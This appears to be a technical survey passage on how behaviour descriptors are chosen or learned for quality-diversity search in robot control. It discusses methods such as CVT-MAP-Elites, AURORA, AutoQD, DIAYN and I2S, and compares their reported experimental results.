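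CVT-MAP-Elites, which Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe, lets the user set the number of cells directly. It scatters many random points through the behaviour space, groups them into, say, 10,000 clusters, and uses the centre of each cluster to define a cell. Each new policy goes into the cell with the nearest centre. In a test on the six-legged robot, it performed equally well with descriptors of 12, 24 and 36 dimensions.

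This solves the memory problem, but each cell covers a much wider range of behaviour. Ten thousand cells in 36 dimensions are equivalent to about 1.3 bins per dimension, so policies that differ clearly in one coordinate will often compete for the same cell. The random points must also resemble real behaviour. When the descriptor was a maze robot's whole path, with up to 1,000 numbers, uniformly random points didn't work because they described paths that jumped across the maze in a single step, which the robot can't do. The points had to come from random paths that respected the robot's maximum speed and the maze's boundaries.

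Other methods don't use cells. Unstructured archives compare policies by distance, as novelty search does. RePPO (Hedayatian et al., 2026) compares policies only with others in the same training group. A group of 32 has 496 pairs, however many dimensions the descriptor has, but such a small group can't cover a large behaviour space.

Distances also don't solve the problem of irrelevant coordinates. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's artificial task, the descriptor could include the positions of up to three irrelevant points. When it included two, 21 of 70 runs failed to find the goal within 2 million evaluations, and when it included all three, 29 failed. A candidate counted as new whenever an irrelevant point reached a new place, so the search spent much of its effort on such candidates.

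In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, by contrast, a descriptor with 400 numbers worked about as well as one with two. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the extra numbers add few new differences because a robot's positions at different times are strongly correlated in that maze. They compared a descriptor of eight positions along the route with one of the final position alone, and found no significant difference in the hard maze, where the correlation was high. In the medium maze, where it was lower, the final position alone worked better. On this account, the number of coordinates matters less than how many independent ways they vary.

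A star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors was an exception. The correlation there was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but the eight-position descriptor worked much better. Many robots got stuck in the corridors and finished in nearly the same place after taking different routes. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that a robot's route affects its prospects in this maze, so the final position alone leaves out too much.

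### One lucky run

Most quality-diversity algorithms run each policy once and treat the result as accurate. But results can vary between runs, because sensors are noisy and a robot may start from a slightly different position each time. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) therefore treats a policy as having a distribution of fitness values and a distribution of descriptors, and each run gives one sample from each.

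MAP-Elites makes the effect of this noise worse because it keeps the best result in each cell. Suppose 100 walkers that belong in the same cell all average 0.5 metres per second, with normally distributed noise between runs and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 100 measurements will be about 0.75, so the archive stores that walker with a speed it will rarely reach again. A better walker, averaging 0.6, would then have only about a 7% chance of replacing it.

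Noise in the descriptor puts policies in the wrong cells. If a walker stumbles and spends most of one run on its left foot, the algorithm may store it as a left-footed hopper. The policy is likely to stay in that cell if real hoppers are rare or slow. A user who later picks that cell, perhaps because the robot's right leg is broken, gets a policy that needs both legs. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) attributes the build-up of such lucky policies to elitism, the algorithms' practice of always keeping the best result.

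The simplest remedy is to run every policy several times and average the results. Ten runs per policy would reduce the standard deviation of the measured speed from 0.1 to about 0.03, but the search would take ten times as long. Averaging can also create errors. If a robot finishes half its runs in one corner of a maze and half in another, the algorithm would store it in a cell midway between them, where it never stops.

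Another approach is to prefer policies that behave consistently. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) contrasts the "illusory" archive that a noisy search returns with a corrected one. It proposes ARIA, which adjusts each stored policy so that its descriptor varies less between runs and its fitness increases. These aims can conflict, since the fastest gait may also be the least reliable. *Extract-QD Framework* treats the balance between performance and reproducibility as a separate problem, because users may want different trade-offs.

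### What a better descriptor could fix

The failure in the large mazes came from using facing direction as the descriptor, and replacing it with final position fixed the problem. Noise is mostly a problem with the evaluation, though some descriptors are more sensitive to it than others. One wrong turn can completely change a robot's final position, but one stumble in a long run barely changes the share of time each foot is on the ground.

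Any descriptor short enough to be useful must leave something out. A descriptor that recorded everything would treat almost every run as new, and no search could cover its behaviour space. The designer can only choose which differences to omit. Policies can game the descriptor when it omits something that matters and training pushes them towards a particular descriptor value. Using the same descriptor only to sort existing behaviours puts no pressure on policies to exploit the omission.

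The designer's choice is harder because the best descriptor for the search may not be the one the user needs. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal made the search more than twice as fast, but a user who cared which side of the diagonal the point was on would need the unfolded descriptor. In the hardest of Pugh and colleagues' mazes, final position was the better descriptor to search with, even though the user wanted robots that faced in different directions.

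## Can a descriptor be learned from the agent's own behaviour?

A designer who doesn't know which differences between behaviours will matter can record everything the agent's sensors pick up and have an algorithm condense it into a descriptor. Nobody has to label behaviours or solve the task first. But the algorithm needs a rule for what to keep, and the main methods differ in which rule they use.

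### Raw states as a descriptor

The simplest approach is to use raw data as the descriptor, with no learning. Conti and colleagues used the Atari console's memory, and one could also use a robot's joint angles at every step or a picture of where it ended up. Such a descriptor works for any task where these data exist, but it is very large. A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, far too many for a grid.

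Distances between raw pictures can also be misleading. Suppose a robot appears as a block of 9 dark pixels on a plain floor. Once it has moved far enough that the old and new blocks don't overlap, the two pictures differ in 18 pixels. The distance between them is therefore the same whether the robot moves 5 pixels or 50.

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes two earlier remedies. One research group reduced each picture to a short hash and counted the positions at which two hashes differed. Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games, shrinks pictures of the screen until many look identical, and adjusts the resolution to get the desired number of distinct pictures. Neither method learns which parts of a picture carry information about behaviour.

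### Autoencoders and AURORA

Grillotti and Cully's method, AURORA, learns the compression while the search runs. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns the sensor data into a few numbers, 10 by default, which AURORA uses as the descriptor. The decoder reconstructs the data from these numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the numbers come to hold the information that helps most in reconstructing the data.

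1. Run some random controllers and encode their sensor data with an untrained encoder.
2. Search as usual for a while, encoding the sensor data of each new controller.
3. Train the encoder further on the sensor data of every controller in the archive.
4. Recompute every stored descriptor with the updated encoder, and drop controllers that are now too close to others.
5. Return to step 2. The encoder updates come after iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, because the archive changes more slowly as it fills up.

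Each round of training changes where every behaviour lies in the behaviour space. Two gaits that were far apart may end up close together, and the archive may then drop one of them, although neither gait has changed. The scale of the space is also arbitrary, so a fixed minimum distance between stored controllers would make little sense. AURORA instead raises the minimum distance when the archive is above a target size and lowers it when the archive is below that size.

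Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each version. For a maze robot and a six-legged robot, AURORA received an overhead picture taken at the end of each episode. For an arm that pushes an air-hockey puck, it received 50 successive positions of the puck. They evaluated the archives with a hand-designed descriptor that AURORA did not receive, the final position of the robot or puck, and divided the space of these positions into 1,600 cells. In all three tasks, AURORA covered nearly as much of this space as the same search did when it used the final position directly.

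The archive's fitness was also close to the hand-designed version's for the two robots, but lower for the puck. Many of the learned descriptors corresponded to different routes to the same place, so the archive held more varied routes but a less efficient arm movement for each destination. The six-legged robot also ended in more varied orientations when the learned descriptor had more than two numbers, and in some runs it learned to roll onto its back.

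These results depend on the choice of sensor. Grillotti and Cully chose data that always contained the final position, such as a picture from a camera above the arena. The experiments show that an encoder can preserve this information without being explicitly trained to, but not that it would extract the information from less suitable data.

The learned descriptor also depended on the order in which the search found behaviours. When the descriptor had only two numbers per controller, some maze robots that finished close together had very different descriptors. When Grillotti and Cully trained a fresh encoder on the same final archive, the map became much more coherent. A related problem arose when they chose parents that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, on the theory that these were surprising. For the six-legged robot, coverage fell significantly after 5,000 iterations, possibly because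 outliers built up in the archive and made the encoder worse.

### Learning the grid as well

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, modified this approach so that training also produces the cells of the archive. VQ-Elites uses an autoencoder with a codebook, a fixed number of points in behaviour space that each define a cell. The network replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of these points before decoding it, and training moves the points towards the data. The codebook had 2,000 points for a wheeled robot and 400 for a robot arm with seven joints.

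In an open room, MAP-Elites with a hand-designed grid had the highest QD score, which is the sum of the best fitness in every filled cell. In an L-shaped room, VQ-Elites scored higher and covered much more of the space, because the hand-designed grid had cells in places the robot could not reach. VQ-Elites also did better when Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis restricted some of the arm's joints. It had the advantage in these tests because it did not need the walls or joint limits as input. A designer who knew them could have made a better grid by hand.

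AURORA did poorly in these tests. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis used the published settings on a variation of its maze task and consulted its developers, but could not reproduce the original results. AURORA worked well only after they added two features. One keeps every coordinate of the behaviour space between −1 and 1. The other is an early phase in which a new policy takes over its cell regardless of fitness, which gives the encoder more varied data before fitness starts to decide which policies are kept.

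### AutoQD: comparing policies by their occupancy measures

A descriptor learned by reconstructing images need not capture how policies differ. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) instead starts from the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. If the agent observes the full state, then under standard assumptions each policy that depends only on the current state has its own occupancy measure, so this step loses no information about the policy.

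The next requirement is a distance between occupancy measures. Comparing them entry by entry fails for a robot, because its positions and joint angles are continuous and two policies may never visit exactly the same state. AutoQD uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which gives partial credit for visiting nearby states. If *x* and *y* are two state-action pairs written as lists of numbers, their similarity is

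*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The distance between two policies is then given by

MMD² = (average *k* within policy 1) + (average *k* within policy 2) − 2 · (average *k* between the policies)

For two robots that stand still, with their actions ignored and σ set to 1, the MMD is about 0.10 when they are 0.1 apart, 0.89 when they are 1 apart, and 1.41 when they are either 5 or 50 apart. The designer has to choose σ, and this choice determines which differences count as small and which count as complete. AutoQD sets σ from the number of state and action readings, after rescaling the state readings.

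Computing this for every pair of policies would be slow, and it would give distances but no coordinates for an archive. AutoQD therefore approximates the similarity with *D* random waves:

φ(*x*) = √(2/*D*) · [cos(*w*₁ · *x* + *b*₁), …, cos(*w*_D · *x* + *b*_D)]

The algorithm draws the directions and frequencies *w* and the offsets *b* at random once and keeps them fixed. Two nearby points are at almost the same phase of every wave, so their cosines are nearly equal and the products add up, while distant points are at unrelated phases and the products mostly cancel. With enough waves, φ(*x*) · φ(*y*) is close to *k*(*x*, *y*).

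The embedding of a policy π is the discounted average of these features over its runs:

ψ(π) = average over runs of (1 − γ) · [φ(*x*₀) + γφ(*x*₁) + γ²φ(*x*₂) + …]

The squared distance between two embeddings is ψ₁ · ψ₁ + ψ₂ · ψ₂ − 2ψ₁ · ψ₂. Each product is an average of φ(*x*) · φ(*y*), which approximates *k*(*x*, *y*). The three terms therefore approximate the three terms of MMD², so distances between embeddings approximate distances between occupancy measures.

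Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the error shrinks as the numbers of runs and waves grow. The last step of the printed proof uses a reversed inequality to turn a bound on squared distances into one on distances. Convergence still follows, though at a slower rate than the theorem states, because |*a* − *b*| is never more than √|*a*² − *b*²| when *a* and *b* are positive. The theorem also gives little reassurance about the experiments, which used five runs per policy. With so few runs, even the stated bound is uninformative for errors below about 1.27, and the largest possible MMD is 1.41.

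The better evidence comes from experiments. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis ran 400 policies 32 times each, and AutoQD's descriptors usually varied far less between runs than AURORA's or the hand-designed ones. On one robot, using two or ten runs per policy instead of five made little difference to the results.

### From a hundred numbers to four

The embedding has 100 numbers in the main experiments, which is still too many for a grid. AutoQD reduces it to four with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. AutoQD gives more weight to policies with higher fitness, so the directions mainly reflect differences between good policies. It then rescales each of the four numbers so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1.

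The search uses CMA-MAE, an algorithm that samples policies from normal distributions and shifts those distributions towards samples that improved the archive. The archive divides each of the four dimensions into 10 bins, giving 10,000 cells. After iterations 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of 500, AutoQD repeats the PCA on the current archive, which redefines the four numbers. Unlike AURORA's encoder, the embedding stays the same apart from updates to the scaling of the readings.

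Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five other methods on six simulated robots, with three runs each. One method used hand-designed descriptors, which for every robot except Swimmer were the share of time each foot touched the ground. Two were versions of AURORA, one encoding the last state and the other, LSTM-Aurora, encoding the trajectory. The remaining two, SMERL and DvD-ES, each train a small fixed group of policies.

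The table compares AutoQD, the hand-designed descriptors and LSTM-Aurora on two measures. The QD score comes from sorting each method's policies into an archive with the hand-designed descriptor. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct behaviours and is 1 if all policies behave alike.

| Robot | QD score (× 10,000): AutoQD | Hand-designed | LSTM-Aurora | Vendi score: AutoQD | Hand-designed | LSTM-Aurora |
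|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 19.2 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

AutoQD had the highest QD score on every robot, even though the score uses the same hand-designed descriptor as the method it was compared with. On Ant, AutoQD's policies filled 2,046 of the cells defined by that descriptor, compared with 918 for the other method. This fits the earlier finding in large mazes that the best descriptor for searching may not be the one that defines the desired archive.

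However, part of the gap probably comes from the search algorithm. With the hand-designed descriptor, CMA-MAE's best policy for BipedalWalker had an average return of 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD, so it had barely learned the task. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis gave the same hand-designed descriptors to PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses policy gradients, its best policy was better than AutoQD's on five of the six robots, and it filled more of the hand-designed cells than AutoQD on three.

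The Vendi scores favour AutoQD to some extent, because they measure similarity with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis drew a separate, larger set of random waves for the evaluation. This keeps AutoQD from benefiting from a lucky draw of waves, but the evaluation still defines difference the way AutoQD does. Even so, the hand-designed descriptor scored higher than AutoQD on Walker2d, and the simpler version of AURORA scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah.

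Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also changed the friction and the robot's mass in BipedalWalker after training, then picked the best policy from each archive. Summed over all settings, AutoQD scored 1,430 for friction and 296 for mass, against 1,309 and 272 for the strongest versions of AURORA. Most of AutoQD's policies performed badly under the changes, but a few performed very well, which is enough if the user can test the policies.

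### Making a code recoverable from behaviour

Another family of methods learns behaviours by making them easy to tell apart. In DIAYN, short for *Diversity Is All You Need*, the algorithm draws a code *z* at random at the start of each run, say a number from 1 to 4, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, takes each state the agent visits and estimates which code the policy received. The policy's reward at each step is

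log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct code and *p* is the probability of drawing that code. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the state, meaning how much the state reveals about the code. The discriminator's output works as a learned descriptor, since it condenses a state into one probability per code.

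With four codes, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess, 1.36 if it gives the correct code a probability of 0.97, and 1.39 if it gives the correct code a probability of 1. A robot could reach 1.36 by leaning at a slightly different angle for each code. Walking to a different corner of the room for each code would add at most 0.03, so the robot has little incentive to leave its starting place.

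*Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) describes several successors to DIAYN. DADS replaces the discriminator with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the code, which encourages skills with predictable effects. Neither DIAYN nor DADS uses the task reward, so SMERL trains distinguishable policies whose return stays close to the optimum. A simpler variant adds the diversity reward to the task reward.

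Chalumeau and colleagues compared four mutual-information methods with four quality-diversity methods, including AURORA, on seven simulated tasks. They ran each method for two hours on the same type of graphics processor, with five repeats. The mutual-information methods don't normally build large archives, so the researchers saved the policies they produced during training into one. In the four tasks where the researchers scored archives by final position, they also set these methods to make final positions distinguishable.

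A quality-diversity method had the highest QD score in all seven tasks, but mutual-information methods found the best single policy in four. DADS's performance depended heavily on its settings. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that the QD score favours MAP-Elites, which searched with the same descriptors used for scoring.

AURORA had no such advantage, and its QD score was 20% to 36% below that of MAP-Elites in five tasks and 9% and 32% above it in the other two. On a four-legged robot, its score was 64% of that of MAP-Elites, whereas in Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's results, the version that encodes the last state reached only 3% of the hand-designed method's score on a similar robot. The two groups used different search algorithms and encoders, so results for "AURORA" may depend as much on these choices as on learning descriptors with an autoencoder.

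Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether the policies were useful in new conditions, by changing gravity or weakening one leg after training. A quality-diversity method did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. Versions with learned descriptors did almost as well as those with hand-designed ones.

The researchers then placed hurdles in front of HalfCheetah, a running robot, and trained a controller to switch between its stored skills every ten steps. Only two methods, PGA-MAP-Elites and DIAYN with the task reward added, produced skills that let it jump several hurdles in a row. Both versions of AURORA had scored higher than DIAYN on this robot by QD score, the usual measure of an archive's diversity, but their skills didn't get it over the hurdles.

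### One object for descriptors and rewards

Behavioural foundation models learn features from a large set of recorded behaviour, without any reward. As Bendib and colleagues explain, the features φ(*s*) turn a state into a list of numbers. The successor features ψ of a policy are the expected discounted sum of φ over the states it will visit. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, *r*(*s*) = φ(*s*) · *z*, then the policy's expected return is

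return = ψ · *z*

This is the same relation as Abbeel and Ng's, except that here the algorithm learns the features. The list ψ describes what the policy does and *z* specifies what the user wants, so the model connects a descriptor to a family of rewards.

The model also contains a policy that takes *z* as an input and is trained to maximise the corresponding reward. For a new reward function, the user takes a sample of states with their rewards and finds the weights that fit the rewards with the least squared error. These weights have a direct formula, so finding them needs no further training.

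The relation also lets us interpret distances between descriptors. Two policies with nearly the same ψ earn nearly the same return under every reward that the features can express with moderate weights, as with Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. Similarly, AutoQD's distance, the MMD, is the largest difference in average reward between two policies over all rewards in a certain class of smooth functions.

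Neither guarantee covers rewards outside the family. If the features don't record whether a vase is broken, no choice of *z* can express a preference for an intact one.

### Searching inside a pretrained model

Bendib and colleagues combine these models with quality-diversity search, but they keep a hand-designed descriptor instead of using ψ. A person also still supplies the fitness function. Their method, BFM-QD, stores a code *z* of 50 numbers in each cell instead of a network with about 20,000 parameters. It alters a code, runs the pretrained policy with it, and files the result under the hand-designed descriptor.

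The experiments covered 18 tasks with four simulated robots, and each run used 200,000 evaluations. On two walking robots, BFM-QD had a modest advantage over methods that alter network parameters. In a maze for a four-legged robot and a task where an arm moves a cube, the other methods had QD scores near zero, while BFM-QD found many good behaviours.

The pretraining explains much of this. An archive built from 10,000 random codes was already better and more varied than one built from 10,000 random networks, and an untrained model of the same design did significantly worse. Blending two stored codes tended to produce useful intermediate behaviour, whereas blending network parameters gave no consistent benefit.

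Bendib and colleagues also improved policies using the formula for inferring *z*. The algorithm works out which code *z*\* best fits the fitness observed so far, then moves each selected code 2% of the way towards it. This improved policies as much as policy-gradient updates did, without training a critic. Moving the codes all the way to *z*\* would have made all the policies the same.

The recorded data limit what such a model can do. Models trained on random exploration worked better than models trained on expert demonstrations, because the expert data covered fewer behaviours. Data from an earlier quality-diversity search were also worse than exploration data, because that search had concentrated on refining behaviours it had already found. BFM-QD doesn't retrain the model during the search, so it can't find behaviours outside what the model has learned.

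### When the largest differences are unimportant

PCA keeps what varies most among the stored policies, an autoencoder keeps what helps most to reconstruct the data, and a discriminator keeps whatever distinguishes the codes. Each is useful only if the differences it selects are the ones that matter to the user.

The differences that a descriptor learned by PCA keeps depend on how the data are scaled. Suppose many cleaning-robot policies are run in a large room, and each coordinate of the robot's final position has a variance of 9 across policies. One policy in 50 always breaks a vase. If the data record this as 1 or 0, its variance is about 0.02, so PCA with two dimensions will keep the position and discard the vase. Dividing each quantity by its standard deviation would give all three the same variance, but PCA would then have no basis for keeping one over another.

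AutoQD's weaker results show how this can go wrong. Many of its HalfCheetah policies slid slowly along the ground with small, rapid leg movements, even though they differed by AutoQD's measure. On Walker2d, its policies varied mainly in their lower joints and rarely lifted the legs fully. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest that the search finds these stable movements early, after which the four-number descriptor mostly captures variations on them and directs the search towards similar ones.

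Giving fitter policies more weight could help, but it could also make this worse. If the best policies found so far only avoid falling over, the descriptor will mostly distinguish ways of not falling over. In a test on Walker2d with eight runs per version, the weighting made no significant difference. Another option is to give the descriptor more dimensions. On BipedalWalker, going from one to four increased diversity but lowered the average fitness of the stored policies.

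A discriminator can use small differences as well as large ones, which creates a different problem. If the robot broke the vase under code 1 and left it intact under code 2, the two codes would be perfectly distinguishable afterwards, so the diversity reward would encourage the robot to break the vase whenever it received code 1.

### Distracting inputs

Most of these experiments used simulations where little moved except the robot and the objects it pushed. A real camera would also record people, shadows and screens, and the methods would respond to them differently.

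An autoencoder is the most vulnerable to irrelevant detail. Suppose a flickering screen covers 400 pixels of the picture and the robot covers 9. Encoding the state of the screen reduces the reconstruction error much more than encoding the robot's position, so training will tend to use the descriptor's few numbers for the screen. A discriminator should learn not to use the screen as long as the agent can't influence it, because the screen then contains no information about the code. It could still use something trivial that the agent does control, such as the angle of the agent's shadow.

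AutoQD's exact distances are fairly robust to pure noise. A reading that is independent of the policy and of all other readings multiplies every average of *k* by the same constant, so all squared distances shrink by the same factor and policies keep their order of similarity. But AutoQD estimates these distances from a few runs. If a lamp is randomly on or off for the whole of each run, its recorded value, averaged over five runs, has a variance of 0.05 between policies, although no policy affects it. PCA on such averages would rank the lamp above the vase, whose variance is 0.02.

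Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis came closest to testing this, using pictures of a small robot in a mostly unchanging room. Early in the search, many pictures were nearly identical, which biased the model. They fixed this by removing pictures in which the robot's pixels overlapped too much, but to do so they had to specify that the robot was the part of the picture that mattered.

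## Can a descriptor be learned from solved tasks?

Solved tasks also provide information about which parts of behaviour matter. If robots that get through mazes differ from untrained ones mainly in what they do at a blocked path, a search in a new maze should probably look for variety in that behaviour and ignore flickering screens. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2016) turns this idea into a method and defines what would make a descriptor the best one.

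### Learning from many mazes

In their terms, a task is one environment with its own test of success, such as a particular maze. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as all the mazes that a certain program can generate. The method has three stages:

1. Run novelty search with a generic descriptor on many training tasks.
2. From each run that succeeds, save the behaviour of the first individual evaluated and of the one that solved the task. Use these records to compute a new descriptor.
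3. Run novelty search with the new descriptor on other tasks from the same domain or a related one.

The learning happens once per domain, so its cost matters less the more tasks there are to solve.

For a domain *D* and a search algorithm *A*, Meyerson and colleagues call a descriptor *b* optimal if it maximises

P(*A* succeeds on *T* when it uses *b*), where *T* is a random task from *D*

This definition makes the choice of descriptor an empirical question, but the answer depends on the algorithm and the domain. The best descriptor for novelty search may not be the best for MAP-Elites, and the best one for mazes with five walls may not suit mazes with fifty. The definition also counts only solved tasks, so two descriptors with the same success rate count as equally good, even if one leads to robots that break vases on the way.

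Nobody can compute this optimum directly. The researchers instead reason that a search should move quickly from the behaviours in its initial population to behaviours that solve at least one task, then explore those thoroughly. They propose two rules of thumb for doing this.

### Action frequencies and their weights

The generic descriptor, called SPIRIT, records what the robot does in each situation it senses:

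*f*(*s*, *a*) = (times the robot took action *a* in sensed state *s*) / (times it was in *s*)

If the robot never encounters sensor state *s*, each of its *m* possible actions in that state gets the value 1/*m*. The list has the same length and meaning in every maze, but it omits where the robot went and the order of its actions. The robot has ten on-off sensors and three actions, so the list has at most 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 entries.

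Each rule gives every entry *k* a weight and multiplies the entry by it before measuring distances. Here *sₖ* is the entry's value in one successful behaviour, *s̄ₖ* is its average over all successful behaviours, and *īₖ* is its average over the initial behaviours:

- I2S: *wₖ* = average of |*sₖ* − *īₖ*|^*p* over the successful behaviours
- XS: *wₖ* = average of |*sₖ* − *s̄ₖ*|^*p* over the successful behaviours

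I2S emphasises entries where successful robots differ from initial ones, and XS emphasises entries where successful robots differ from each other. The following made-up example uses two successful robots and *p* = 1.

| Entry | Initial average | Successful robots | I2S weight | XS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward when the only clear path leads away from the goal | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
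| Go forward when the goal is straight ahead | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Go forward when there is a tree to the left | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Both successful robots usually follow the path away from the goal, so I2S gives that entry the largest weight, while XS gives it a small one. A larger *p* exaggerates the differences between weights. With *p* = 8, the value used in all the performance tests, the first I2S weight is about 470 times the second rather than twice the second.

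### Six kinds of maze

The mazes were 20 cells wide and 20 high, with five internal walls. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and had 200 steps to reach the goal. In "complex" mazes the shortest route was at least 80 long, while "simple" mazes had no minimum. "Open" mazes lacked the outer walls around the starting chamber, so the robot could wander into empty space. Novelty search had failed under this condition in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. "Forest" mazes had trees in about a quarter of the cells outside, and the robot had six extra sensors to detect them.

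The tests covered simple and complex versions of closed mazes, open mazes and open forest mazes. For the four kinds without trees, the researchers trained on 20,649 initial and successful behaviours from complex closed mazes. For the two kinds with trees, they compared training in simple closed forest mazes (3,836 behaviours) with training in simple open forest mazes (2,211). They then tested each method on 5,000 new mazes of each kind, with up to 10,000 evaluations per maze, except that they tested the unweighted SPIRIT descriptor on only 959 complex open forest mazes because it was so slow there.

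I2S solved a larger share of each of the six kinds of maze than XS, unweighted SPIRIT, objective-guided search, and novelty search with either the final position or the sequence of actions as its descriptor. Its lead was largest in the complex open forest. In the mazes without trees, unweighted SPIRIT also beat the other methods without learning, so part of I2S's improvement over the final-position descriptor came from the choice of generic descriptor.

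The weights from the complex mazes were mostly easy to interpret. Eight of the ten entries with the largest I2S weights were actions that help a robot escape dead ends by not heading straight for the goal. Nine of the ten with the smallest non-zero weights were actions that could never occur on a shortest route.

Training in closed mazes gave better results in the forest than training in open mazes. A robot in a closed maze never senses a tree, so every entry that involves a tree stays at 1/3 in both initial and successful behaviours and has a weight of zero. Robots that later wander among trees therefore get no credit for finding new ways to react to them. Training in open mazes leaves some weight on these entries because some robots get out and encounter trees.

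This helped because the trees were irrelevant. But the rule gives zero weight to anything that never appears in training. If a button that opened a door had appeared only in the test mazes, the new descriptor would have given the button zero weight too.

### Weighting features by fitness

An algorithm can also estimate which features matter while it is still searching for a solution to a single task. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, start from a formal list of the robots and objects in a task and their properties. They derive features such as the number of robots in a group, their average speed and their distance from an object. The average and final values of these features, together with the length of the run, give 21 to 27 numbers per task. Each number *k* then gets the weight

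*wₖ* = 0.25 + *I*(*F*; *k*)

where *I*(*F*; *k*) is the mutual information between the number and the fitness *F*, estimated from the current population. The constant prevents any feature from disappearing completely.

The experiments used three tasks for groups of simulated robots, with 20 runs per method. The robots had to escape through a closing gate, share a charging station, or catch a prey. Novelty search with fitness as a second objective found better solutions than a search for fitness alone, whichever descriptor it used. The weights significantly improved the best fitness only in the charging task. Hand-designed descriptors were still slightly better than the weighted ones for the gate and the charging station.

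The benefit may be small because the weights largely reproduce the fitness function. Fitness in the charging task combined the number of surviving robots with their average energy, and these two features had the highest mutual information. A descriptor that closely follows fitness can be a poor guide in a deceptive task, as distance to the exit was in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Meyerson's rules partly avoid this problem because they use the behaviour of robots that eventually succeeded, which includes moves away from the goal.

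### Making room for useful behaviour

Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, adapt a descriptor to a task by rescaling the distances between controllers. Their method, RUDA, builds on AURORA, which learns to compress sensor data without using any information about a task. Every ten iterations, a separate program tries to solve the task with the controllers in the archive, and RUDA saves the controllers that the program used. A new controller's relevance is 1 divided by its average distance to the 15 nearest saved controllers. RUDA multiplies the new controller's distances to all others by its relevance.

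Suppose a new controller must be at least 0.2 from every stored one to enter the archive, and two candidates are each 0.3 from their nearest neighbour. The first is on average 0.5 from the useful controllers, so its relevance is 2, and multiplying its distance by this gives 0.6. The second is on average 4 from them, so its relevance is 0.25 and its distance becomes 0.075, which is too small to enter. The archive therefore fills up with small variations on useful behaviour and keeps fewer examples of everything else.

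Grillotti and Cully ran three tasks on a simulated six-legged robot, ten times each. When the robot had to walk to a series of targets, RUDA's archive got it there in fewer moves than AURORA's, but an archive based on final position did best. When it had to move forward as fast as possible, RUDA's best gait went further than AURORA's or the hand-designed descriptor's. RUDA's archive was less varied overall in this task, but more varied among gaits that covered at least 1.4 metres in three seconds.

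Grillotti and Cully gave the fitness function to AURORA but not to RUDA. However, in the forward-walking task, the program that chose useful controllers took the ten that had travelled furthest, and the fitness function measured the same distance.

### Evolving the descriptor

The weighting rules above are guesses about which features will help. Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020), in *Learning behaviour-performance maps with meta-evolution*, instead test many descriptors and keep the ones that work. Each candidate is a set of weights that combines 15 hand-picked features into three numbers. The algorithm builds a MAP-Elites archive with each candidate and scores it by the average distance a six-legged robot with a damaged leg travels using the archive's gaits. It then generates new weights close to those that scored best. A database of 500,000 earlier controllers reduces the computation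 needed, because the algorithm can sort them under a new descriptor without running them again.

*On the use of feature-maps and parameter control for improved quality-diversity meta-evolution* (Bossens and Tarapore, 2021) found that replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network increased the archive's score 15-fold on a simulated robot arm. Their *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution* (2021) then compared evolved descriptors with other automatic methods on the six-legged robot. They evolved some descriptors for performance after damage and others for performance on obstacle courses. The table gives the average distance, in metres, that all the controllers in an archive covered in five seconds, under damage and obstacles reserved for testing.

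| Descriptor | Data it starts from | New damage | New obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved for damage | Hand-picked features | 4.49 | 3.63 |
| Evolved for damage | Trajectory | 4.19 | 2.73 |
| Evolved for obstacles | Hand-picked features | 4.78 | 4.16 |
| Evolved for obstacles | Trajectory | 4.06 | 2.83 |
| AURORA | Trajectory | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| CVT-MAP-Elites | Trajectory | 3.42 | 2.64 |

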